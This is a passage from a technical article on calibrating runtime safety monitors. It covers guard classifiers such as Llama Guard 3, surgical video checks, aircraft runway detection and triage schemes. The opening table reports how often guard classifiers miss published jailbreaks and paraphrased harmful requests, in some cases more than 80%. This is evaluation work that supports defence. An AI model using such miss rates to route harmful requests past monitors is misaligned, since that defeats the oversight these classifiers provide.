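| Classifier | Published jailbreaks | Paraphrased requests | Requests with attack suffixes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa | 82.5% → 98.5% | 39.5% → 78.5% | 58.5% → 60.5% |
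| Text-Moderation | 79% → 81% | 36.5% → 37% | 90% → 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54% → 56% | 17.5% → 19% | 63% → 73% |
| ShieldGemma | 69% → 76.5% | 19% → 19.5% | 47% → 53% |

Every changed prompt in this test had the label "harmful", so these figures are also the detection rates of an any-label monitor that accepts empty sets. With Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma, such a monitor would have missed more than 80% of the paraphrased requests, even after recalibration. Some of these misses may be labelling errors, because the model that wrote the paraphrases sometimes produced a refusal instead.

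Recalibration failed for Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma because it gave every old example the same weight. The weights came from a simple model that learned to tell old prompts from new ones using the classifier's internal state, which consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. With so many numbers and only a few hundred examples, the model could separate the two groups perfectly. Every old example then looked completely unlike the new prompts and got the lowest permitted weight. Equal weights leave the calibration data effectively unchanged, so the threshold barely moved.

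Leong then compressed the internal state to 32 numbers before calculating the weights. For the published jailbreaks, coverage rose to 88.5% with Llama Guard 3 and 89.5% with ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the weights became equal again for both classifiers. Leong did not test whether compression restores coverage for the other two kinds of change, or measure how many prompts the recalibrated monitors would reject.

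The calibration set also contained only harmless prompts, so coverage of harmful ones was not guaranteed even before the wording changed. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of new wording from the effect of missing harmful examples. Calibrating on harmful prompts would fix the lack of examples, but a service would still need new ones when people find new ways to phrase harmful requests.

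### Repeated checks

Suppose an all-labels monitor checks a robot once per second and falsely rejects 5% of safe outputs. If the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a safe 20-second run is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a run of 20 checks depends on how the checks are related. It is 5% if all 20 always agree and 100% if false alarms never occur twice in the same run. Neighbouring checks usually resemble each other, so they can't be treated as independent. The bound for a single check therefore gives little information about a whole run.

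If a designer limits each check's false-rejection rate to 0.25%, the rate over 20 checks is at most 5%, however the checks depend on each other. But this requires at least 399 safe calibration examples and may produce a needlessly strict threshold.

Calibrating on whole runs is usually better:

1. Record n safe runs and calculate the danger score at every check.
2. Keep only the highest score from each run.
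3. Use the ⌈(n+1)(1−ε)⌉-th smallest of these scores as the threshold.
4. Raise an alarm whenever a score exceeds the threshold.

A safe run has a false alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold. If the runs are exchangeable, the probability of a false alarm is at most ε, however the checks within a run depend on each other. For ε = 0.05, the designer needs at least 19 safe runs. Schirmer and colleagues calibrate their language-model monitor this way, with whole conversations as runs.

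Each run now counts as only one calibration example, however many checks it contains. The threshold is also higher than for a single check, so the monitor may miss more hazards. The guarantee does not cover runs longer than the calibration runs, because they give the score more chances to exceed the threshold. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, make this point about a surgical monitor that checks a video every second. They calibrated it on 90-second videos, so the guarantee covers 90 checks but not a longer recording.

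A threshold calibrated on a small number of runs is unreliable. Leong took the shift detector's highest value from each of 50 harmless streams and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values. About 3% of new harmless streams should then have caused an alarm, but the measured rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. Leong did not test the cause, but the 97th percentile of 50 values depends on only the few highest ones.

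#### Catching the first fault in a run

To limit misses over a run, the monitor has to catch a fault when it first occurs. Pooling every faulty moment from the calibration runs would not ensure this, because long faults would dominate the data and a fault may be hardest to recognise when it starts.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, calibrate on the first fault of each run instead. Their main example is a simulated aircraft that uses a neural network to estimate its position on a runway from camera images. A fault occurs when the estimate is too inaccurate for the controller. The monitor uses an anomaly score, which is higher when the camera images look less familiar. Calibration works as follows:

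1. Record complete runs with the aircraft's true position.
2. In each run with a fault, find the first moment when it occurs and keep the anomaly score from that moment.
3. During a new run, compare each score with those from the m calibration runs that had a fault. Raise an alarm unless the new score is lower than nearly all of them.

The comparison uses the same ranking as the warning system of Luo and colleagues, which needs only one score from each run. An alarm before the fault also counts as a success, so the other checks can only reduce misses. If a run has a fault, the probability that the monitor has raised no alarm by then is at most

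ε + 1/(m + 1) + d

The middle term is the same rounding term as in Luo and colleagues' bound. The last term, d, measures how much the first faults in use differ from those in calibration. It is the total variation distance between their two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the aircraft encounters new weather, d may be large, and nobody can calculate it without further assumptions.

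Sinha and colleagues show how to make d zero when the range of environments stays the same. The designer records the calibration runs with the same controller and uses the true position to trigger the fallback as soon as a fault occurs. At ε = 0.05, the method needs more than 19 runs with a fault, so it may need many more runs in total if faults are rare. The method does not limit false alarms.

### Labels on which experts disagree

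All these guarantees refer to a true label, but sometimes the only available label is the majority vote of a few experts. Xiang and colleagues study such a case in gallbladder surgery. Before placing the first clip, the surgeon should expose the anatomy well enough to avoid injuring the bile duct. The monitor in the study analyzes the video and either confirms that the view is sufficient or prompts the surgeon to check again. Confirming an insufficient view counts as a miss.

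Three experts from a pool of 20 rated each video on three criteria. The view counts as sufficient if most of them agree that it meets each criterion. Suppose 8 of the 20 experts would accept a video. If the three raters are chosen at random and vote on the video as a whole, a majority will accept it 34% of the time. Its "true" label then depends on who rated it, so coverage means agreement with one small panel.

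Of the 495 training videos with an insufficient view, 135 (27%) were disputed, meaning that one of the three experts had accepted them on every criterion. The usual calibration is the any-label rule with separate calibration for the hazard label, the method that protects against missing rare hazards. It sets a threshold using all the insufficient videos together, so that the monitor falsely confirms at most 10% of them on average.

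The researchers fixed their models, thresholds and analysis before downloading the labels of 300 test videos from 18 countries. The usual calibration met its overall target, falsely confirming 25 of the 238 insufficient videos (10.5%). But it falsely confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed ones (20.5%), which at least one expert had fully accepted, compared with 17 of the other 199 (8.5%).

A better model can make this problem worse. If the overall error rate stays at 10%, any improvement on the clear cases lowers the threshold and lets through more disputed ones. With 27% of the insufficient videos disputed, cutting the error rate on clear cases from 6% to 3% raises the error rate on disputed cases from 21% to 29%. Xiang and colleagues prove that higher accuracy has this effect when one model is simply a less noisy version of another.

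The evidence from real models is weaker. Among 11 models tested on the training videos, the more accurate ones tended to confirm more disputed cases, but the uncertainty interval for the correlation included zero. On the test videos, the less accurate of two models falsely confirmed 12 disputed cases, compared with 8 for the other.

#### Calibration that protects disputed cases

The remedy is to give the disputed cases their own limit. Xiang and colleagues call their version certified confirmation. It calculates false confirmations separately for all insufficient videos, for disputed ones, and for several countries and device makers. It also limits confirmations of sufficient videos before the required view is visible. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold and relaxes it step by step:

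1. For each group, count the calibration videos that the monitor would wrongly confirm at this threshold.
2. Calculate how likely such a low count would be if the group's true error rate were 10%.
3. If this probability is at most 10% for every group, relax the threshold further. Otherwise, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

With 90% confidence, every group's error rate is then at most 10%. The monitor uses the same threshold for every video, so nobody has to determine during an operation whether experts would disagree about the view.

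The table compares four ways to calibrate the main model on the training videos. Each result comes from videos that the researchers held out of that calibration. The last column shows how often at least one group exceeded its 10% limit when they repeated the calibration on 1,000 resampled sets:

| Calibration | Disputed videos falsely confirmed | Sufficient videos confirmed on time | A group exceeded its limit |
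|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All insufficient videos, on average | 20.7% | 33.2% | 100% |
| All insufficient videos, with 90% confidence | 17.8% | 33.2% | 100% |
| Every group, on average | 10.4% | 18.0% | 31.8% |
| Every group, with 90% confidence | 5.2% | 10.7% | 1.6% |

Requiring more confidence in the overall error rate hardly helped, because the errors could still concentrate in the disputed group. Separate limits helped but made the monitor much less useful. On the test videos, certified confirmation reduced false confirmations of disputed cases from 8 of 39 to 2, while the share of sufficient videos that the monitor confirmed on time fell from 35% to 10%.

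With so few disputed test videos, a true error rate of up to about 15% is still plausible, so the test does not prove that the monitor met its 10% limit. A confirmation also remained weak evidence that the view was sufficient, because 7 of the 15 videos that the certified monitor confirmed had an insufficient view.

The method also needs enough disputed cases for calibration. Certifying a 10% limit with 90% confidence takes at least 22 videos in each group, and a 1% limit takes 230. Another surgical dataset had only 20 disputed cases, too few for even the 10% limit.

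Many disputed videos may really be sufficient, and the panel of three may have been wrong. Xiang and colleagues estimate that a majority of the full pool would reject 56% of the disputed videos that the usual calibration confirms if the model is about as accurate as theirs, and 23% if the model is ideal. Both estimates depend on assumptions about how opinions vary across the pool, because three votes per video are too few to determine this. More raters per video would help distinguish mistaken confirmations from cases where experts differ.

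## Which rule and which level suit a given system?

Suppose a missed hazard costs m and a false rejection costs r, both in the same unit, such as money or expected injuries. If an output has a probability p of being hazardous, accepting it costs pm on average and rejecting it costs (1 − p)r. Rejecting is cheaper when pm > (1 − p)r, which means when

p > r / (r + m)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false rejection, the monitor should reject every output with more than a 1% chance of being hazardous. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. One of the drone's landing images had a 12% chance of showing a road, so the drone should avoid that patch under the 1% threshold and land on it under the 50% threshold. Chow's rule differs because it penalizes every rejection, including correct ones.

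### Which rule do the costs favour?

A low threshold favours the any-label rule, which rejects an output even if a benign label fits much better than a hazard label. The all-labels rule accepts an output as long as one benign label is plausible, so it suits systems with a high threshold, such as spam filters, where losing a wanted email is usually worse than seeing an unwanted one. With two labels and correct probabilities, a threshold of 50% gives the top-label rule.

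With two labels and one score, either rule can put its cutoff anywhere, and the best cutoff depends on how common hazards are as well as on the costs. The table applies the invented monitor from the section on significance levels to 1,000 outputs, 20 of them hazardous, with costs in units of r.

| Cutoff for the hazard score | Misses | False rejections | Cost if m = r | Cost if m = 99r | Cost if m = 1,000r |
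|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accept everything | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1,980 | 20,000 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 49 | 53 | 445 | 4,049 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 98 | 100 | 296 | 2,098 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 196 | 197 | 295 | 1,196 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 980 | 980 | 980 | 980 |

If missing a hazard and rejecting a safe output are equally bad, the system works better without this monitor. Even above the cutoff of 0.7, only 16 of 65 outputs are hazardous, well below the 50% needed to justify rejecting them. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.6, which correspond to the any-label rule at ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.10, are almost equally good. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the best choice is to reject everything, so the system should not run with this model.

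It makes sense to choose the rule that guarantees whichever error rate does more harm when it rises by one percentage point. Here, an extra point on the miss rate means 0.2 more misses per 1,000 outputs, and an extra point on the false-rejection rate means 9.8 more false rejections. The extra point on the miss rate therefore does more harm if m is more than 49 times r. By this rule of thumb, at a prevalence of π, the any-label rule is better when m/r is above (1 − π)/π, and the all-labels rule is better when it is below.

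### Why the cost rule needs trustworthy probabilities

The cost rule compares p itself with a threshold, so it fails if the model's probabilities are wrong. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested six open language models on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions. The models' average confidence was between 74% and 97%, but their actual error rate ranged from 3% on one dataset to 80% on another. They were most overconfident on the tasks where they were most often wrong.

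Low thresholds are especially hard to get right. To check that outputs with a stated hazard probability of 1% are hazardous 1% of the time, a designer might label 1,000 of them. If the stated probability is correct, about 10 should be hazardous, but chance alone could easily produce 5 or 15.

The conformal bounds hold even if the model's probabilities are wrong, but a p-value does not take prevalence into account. If roads became ten times rarer, the chance that a doubtful image shows a road would fall to roughly a tenth of its previous value, and the cost rule would allow more landings. With separate calibration for each label, the p-value of "road" would stay the same, so the any-label rule would keep rejecting the same images. The designer has to account for costs and prevalence when choosing ε.

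### Measuring the effect on the whole system

The three measurements defined by Guerin and colleagues can combine these costs for a whole monitor. They start from two "returns" for each output, which add up what happens to the system afterwards. The safety return is lower if an accident follows, and the mission return is lower if the system stops doing its job. Averaged over all outputs:

- Safety gain is the safety return with the monitor minus the safety return without it.
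- Residual hazard is the safety return with a perfect model minus the safety return with the actual model and its monitor.
- Availability cost is the mission return without the monitor minus the mission return with it.

In 1,000 outputs, the monitor in the opening section caught 18 hazards, missed 2 and made 49 false rejections. If each missed hazard lowers the safety return by 1 and each false rejection lowers the mission return by 1, the monitor has a safety gain of 0.018, a residual hazard of 0.002 and an availability cost of 0.049.

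If a miss costs m and a false rejection costs r, the average cost per output is m times the residual hazard plus r times the availability cost. The monitor is worth having if m times the safety gain is larger than r times the availability cost. In this example, a miss has to cost at least 2.7 times (0.049/0.018) as much as a false rejection.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* applies these measurements to a small neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The study combined three monitors:

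- A position check rejects an image if the aircraft is outside the range of approach paths for which engineers designed the system.
- An image check rejects an image if its brightness, colour saturation, level of detail or number of edges is unusual compared with the training images.
- A feature check rejects a detection if the values in the network's last layer are unlike those for correct detections in training.

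The last column of the table is not in the study but follows from its other figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Feature | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Position and image | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
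| Position and feature | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| Image and feature | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

The full stack rejected about half of the network's errors, but also 39% of the images it got right. The error rate among accepted images therefore fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Rejecting images at random would have left it at 20.2%.

If every error carries a loss of m and every needless rejection a loss of r, the full stack is hard to justify at any ratio m/r. Below about 4.7, the position and feature checks alone have a lower expected loss than the full stack. Above about 4.6, rejecting every image has a lower expected loss than using the stack, because an image the stack accepts still has a 17.7% chance of being wrong.

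This calculation is harsh in some ways. The study counted a detection as wrong if its box overlapped the true runway by less than 70%, and one such error in a single image would not necessarily endanger a landing. Some of the position check's rejections may also not matter, because the system is not meant to work outside the approved range of approach paths. But the study concludes that availability is still too low for use in safety-critical systems.

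A second test added blur, fog, noise or extra brightness to the images. In 5 of the 15 versions, the image check rejected every image, so it caught every error but availability fell to zero. According to the study, high rejection rates are acceptable for such images because such images are rare in practice. On the images with the strongest noise, the feature check caught only about 6% of the errors.

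### Rejections that are themselves dangerous

Counting each error separately can hide what a rejection does to the system. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that had to brake for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke or sun flare in the camera image, and any alarm from the monitor stopped the car for the rest of the run. They then scored the same monitor in two ways:

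| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each perception error | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed three-quarters of the hazard as measured by perception errors, with little downside. When the measure was what happened to the car, it prevented half of the accidents but reduced availability by 80%.

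Rejecting a benign output can also cause harm directly. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor that checked each landing zone proposed for a drone. If the monitor rejects a safe zone and there is no other, the drone opens its parachute wherever it is, possibly above a road. When they scored the zones separately, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195. When they scored the place where the drone would actually land, the safety gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212. For some images, the safety gain was negative.

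Aborting a landing is risky if the aircraft is short of fuel, and so is an unexpected handover to a driver who has two seconds to react. The penalty for a false rejection, r, has to include these risks. If a needless emergency stop is a tenth as harmful as a collision, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, and a monitor that rejects at 1% makes the car more dangerous.

The fallback may not fully prevent the harm from a real hazard. If rejecting a hazardous output still leaves a loss of f, the threshold becomes r / (r + m − f). With r = 1 and m = 99, increasing f from 0 to 50 raises the threshold from 1% to 2%, and if f is as large as m, rejection never helps.

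These consequences also vary with the situation. A car can stop with little risk on a quiet street but not on a motorway, so a designer might choose a higher ε for the any-label rule on motorways, with separate calibration data for each kind of road.

The choice of hazard labels can matter as much as the costs. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* tested monitors for a network that detects objects on the road. When every missed object counted as an error, a neural-network monitor had a safety gain of 0.033 and an availability cost of 0.050. When only a missed car directly ahead counted, the safety gain was 0.0048 and the availability cost 0.769, so a miss would have to be 160 times as bad as a false rejection to justify the monitor. The paper's proposed monitor had an availability cost of 0.032 in this test, but its safety gain was zero. These figures are rough, because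 safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but they don't.

### Accept, reject or refer

If the system has time for a second look, the designer does not have to choose between the any-label and all-labels rules. A three-way scheme uses both:

1. Accept the output if at least one label is plausible and none of the plausible labels is a hazard label.
2. Reject it if at least one label is plausible and all of the plausible labels are hazard labels.
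3. Refer everything else to a slower check or a person. This includes mixed sets and empty ones.

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes a medical version with two labels. The system releases a case without review if only the negative label is plausible and flags it for urgent review if only the positive label is plausible. All other cases get a standard review.

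With two labels, the scheme refers the same outputs that the single-label rule rejects, but with more labels it can refer fewer. The drone can, without help, land on a patch whose set is {grass, gravel} and reject one whose set is {road, people}. It refers a patch only when the set mixes safe and unsafe labels, as {grass, road} does.

The scheme keeps both error bounds for its automatic decisions, because it can automatically accept a hazardous output or reject a benign one only when the prediction set omits the true label. These two errors together therefore affect at most a share ε of all outputs. With label-conditional coverage, the scheme automatically accepts at most a share ε of hazardous outputs and rejects at most a share ε of benign ones. The designer can also choose a lower ε for hazard labels than for benign ones.

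The invented monitor from the cost table shows the price. At ε = 0.05 for both labels, it accepts outputs with a hazard score below 0.4, rejects those above 0.7 and refers those in between:

| | Accepted | Referred | Rejected | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Truly hazardous | 1 | 3 | 16 | 20 |
| Truly benign | 784 | 147 | 49 | 980 |
| Total | 785 | 150 | 65 | 1,000 |

Both automatic error rates are 5%, but someone has to check 150 outputs. The any-label rule would have rejected all 150, including 147 benign ones, and the all-labels rule would have accepted them all, including three hazards.

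In this example, 49 of the 65 automatic rejections are false, so the bounds do not mean that 95% of such rejections are correct. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies a similar scheme to answers that several language models have debated, likewise warns that coverage does not hold separately for sets with one label.

#### How many outputs need a second look?

Referrals can outnumber automatic decisions. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) used electrical recordings of the uterus to predict premature births. With coverage close to 90%, 72.7% of the prediction sets contained both labels, so the system could decide only 27.3% of cases without referral. In *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* (2026), about a third of the prediction sets contained both labels at the same coverage target, although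 the models ranked patients fairly well.

The driving monitor of Marques and colleagues had a similar share of mixed sets, and no person can review a third of a moving car's camera frames. The slower check would have to be automatic in this case. For example, the car could reduce its speed and use another sensor. The system also has to be safe while it waits for the result.

The reviewer's errors add to the automatic ones. If the reviewer in the example overlooks one of the three referred hazards, the system misses 2 of 20 hazards, or 10%, although the automatic miss rate is 5%. This is quite possible, because only 1 in 50 referred outputs is hazardous.

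*From Debate to Decision* gives the reviewer the list of plausible labels, which leaves fewer options to consider. But the list may omit the true label, so the reviewer should be free to choose a label outside it.

Singh and colleagues derive the highest price per review at which referral saves money. It is the saving from fewer automatic errors, divided by the share of cases referred. In the example with m = 99r:

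1. The best single cutoff in the cost table costs 295r per 1,000 outputs.
2. The three-way scheme has one automatic miss and 49 automatic false rejections, which together cost 99r + 49r = 148r.
3. The saving is 147r for 150 reviews, so each review may cost up to 0.98r.

This calculation, like their break-even formula, assumes that the reviewer is never wrong. If the reviewer misjudges a tenth of the hazardous referrals and a tenth of the benign ones, the extra errors cost about 44r and the highest worthwhile price falls to 0.68r.

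### How much must any rule withhold?

Some targets are impossible to reach without withholding many outputs, however good the monitor is. Suppose a model is wrong on a share μ of all outputs, and the designer wants a share of at most α among those that the system releases. Kotte shows that the system must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

To prove this, let w be the share of outputs withheld. Released outputs contribute at most α(1 − w) to the overall error rate, and withheld ones at most w:

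1. μ ≤ α(1 − w) + w
2. So w(1 − α) ≥ μ − α, and dividing by 1 − α gives the bound.

A 72-billion-parameter model that extracts names from text has an error rate of μ = 0.24. With α = 0.10, the system must withhold at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of its outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, 240 are wrong. If the system withholds 156 outputs and all of them are wrong, 84 errors remain among the 844 released, just under 10%. A 3-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 0.42 on the same task would have to withhold at least 35.6%.

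The bound holds for every rule that withholds outputs, whether or not it uses conformal prediction. In the three-way scheme, both rejected and referred outputs count as withheld. A real monitor usually has to withhold much more than the minimum, because it also stops correct outputs. If its scores are unrelated to whether outputs are wrong, the error rate among released outputs stays at μ, and the monitor can meet the target only by releasing nothing.

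The runway monitors rejected far more images than the minimum. To lower the error rate from 20.2% to 17.7%, a monitor that rejected only wrong detections would have had to reject 3% of the images. The three monitors together rejected 41%. The language-model guardrails that Faulkner and colleagues tested were wrong about 31% to 42% of the time, so a target error rate of 10% required withholding at least 23% to 36% of their verdicts. The share actually withheld was at least 64%.

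When hazards are rare, a perfect monitor needs to reject few outputs. It could lower the share of hazards from 2% to 0.1% by withholding only 1.9% of outputs. The number of outputs a real monitor rejects therefore depends almost entirely on how well it separates hazardous outputs from benign ones.

Kotte recommends measuring μ on labelled data before calibrating. If this minimum is more than the fallback or the reviewers can handle, no rule or significance level will meet the target, and the designer needs a better model or a less strict target. Kotte also tried to certify targets between 5% and 20% for 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. Even the most sensitive of three statistical methods certified only 80 of them. The others often failed because the model's error rate was far above the target.
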